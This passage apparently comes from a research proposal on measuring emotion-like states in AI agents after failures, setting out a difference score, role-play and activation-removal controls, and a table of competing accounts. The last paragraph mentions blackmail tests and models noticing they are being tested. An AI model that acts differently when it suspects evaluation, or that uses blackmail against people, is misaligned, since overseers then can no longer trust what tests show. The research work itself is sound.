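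Suppose "guilty" measures 0.6 with an error and 0.2 without one when the same agent continues, and 0.5 and 0.2 when another copy takes over. Then $D$ is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so most of the error's effect remains when another copy continues the work. Appraisal theory predicts a much larger $D$, because the copy that takes over has done nothing wrong.

A large $D$ could still come from the model role-playing a guilty assistant. Schulz and Scheuber suggest telling another copy to play the character without going through the event that supposedly caused the state. If an agent told to act guilty after a successful report shows the same changes in attention, persistence and later work, the failure itself adds nothing to the effect. This control may be hard to pass, since Sofroniew and colleagues found the same vectors active in explicit role-play and in Claude's normal voice.

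The strongest control leaves the text unchanged. While the agent reads the log, the researcher removes the responsibility signal from the activations and compares the effect with that of removing random signals of the same size. Any difference must come from inside the model. This would also apply Prasad's check to an appraisal the model had learned for itself.

| Account | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
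|---|---|---|
| Appraisal | Guilt and checking after an own error, anger and complaints after another agent's, more repair attempts with control; removing the responsibility signal removes the difference between guilt and anger | Cause and control make no difference, or the difference survives the removal |
| Constructionist | The same cause has different effects in different settings, and they change when the agent learns a new emotion concept for such failures | The effects are the same in every setting and with every concept |
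| Basic emotion | Anger's effects on attention, persistence and action rise and fall together in all tasks; disabling anger spares guilt and sadness | The effects vary independently, or disabling anger damages all three emotions |
| Imitation only | Other models predict the results, $D$ is near zero, or an instruction to act guilty has the same effects | Unpredicted changes in processing that depend on the agent's own failure and are absent in role-play |

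The predictions in more than one row can be right. For example, an agent could appraise its own failures as appraisal theory predicts and also react differently in different settings. The constructionist prediction concerns only learned concepts, not bodily regulation.

The agent may also realise that it is in an experiment, especially in the runs where good repairs keep failing. Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for their blackmail tests because the final version too often noticed that it was being tested. The researcher should check the agent's reasoning for this suspicion and report the results with and without the runs where it appears. Unexplained failures also occur in ordinary software work, so the control conditions can use faults that a real agent might meet, such as a server that keeps restoring an old file.
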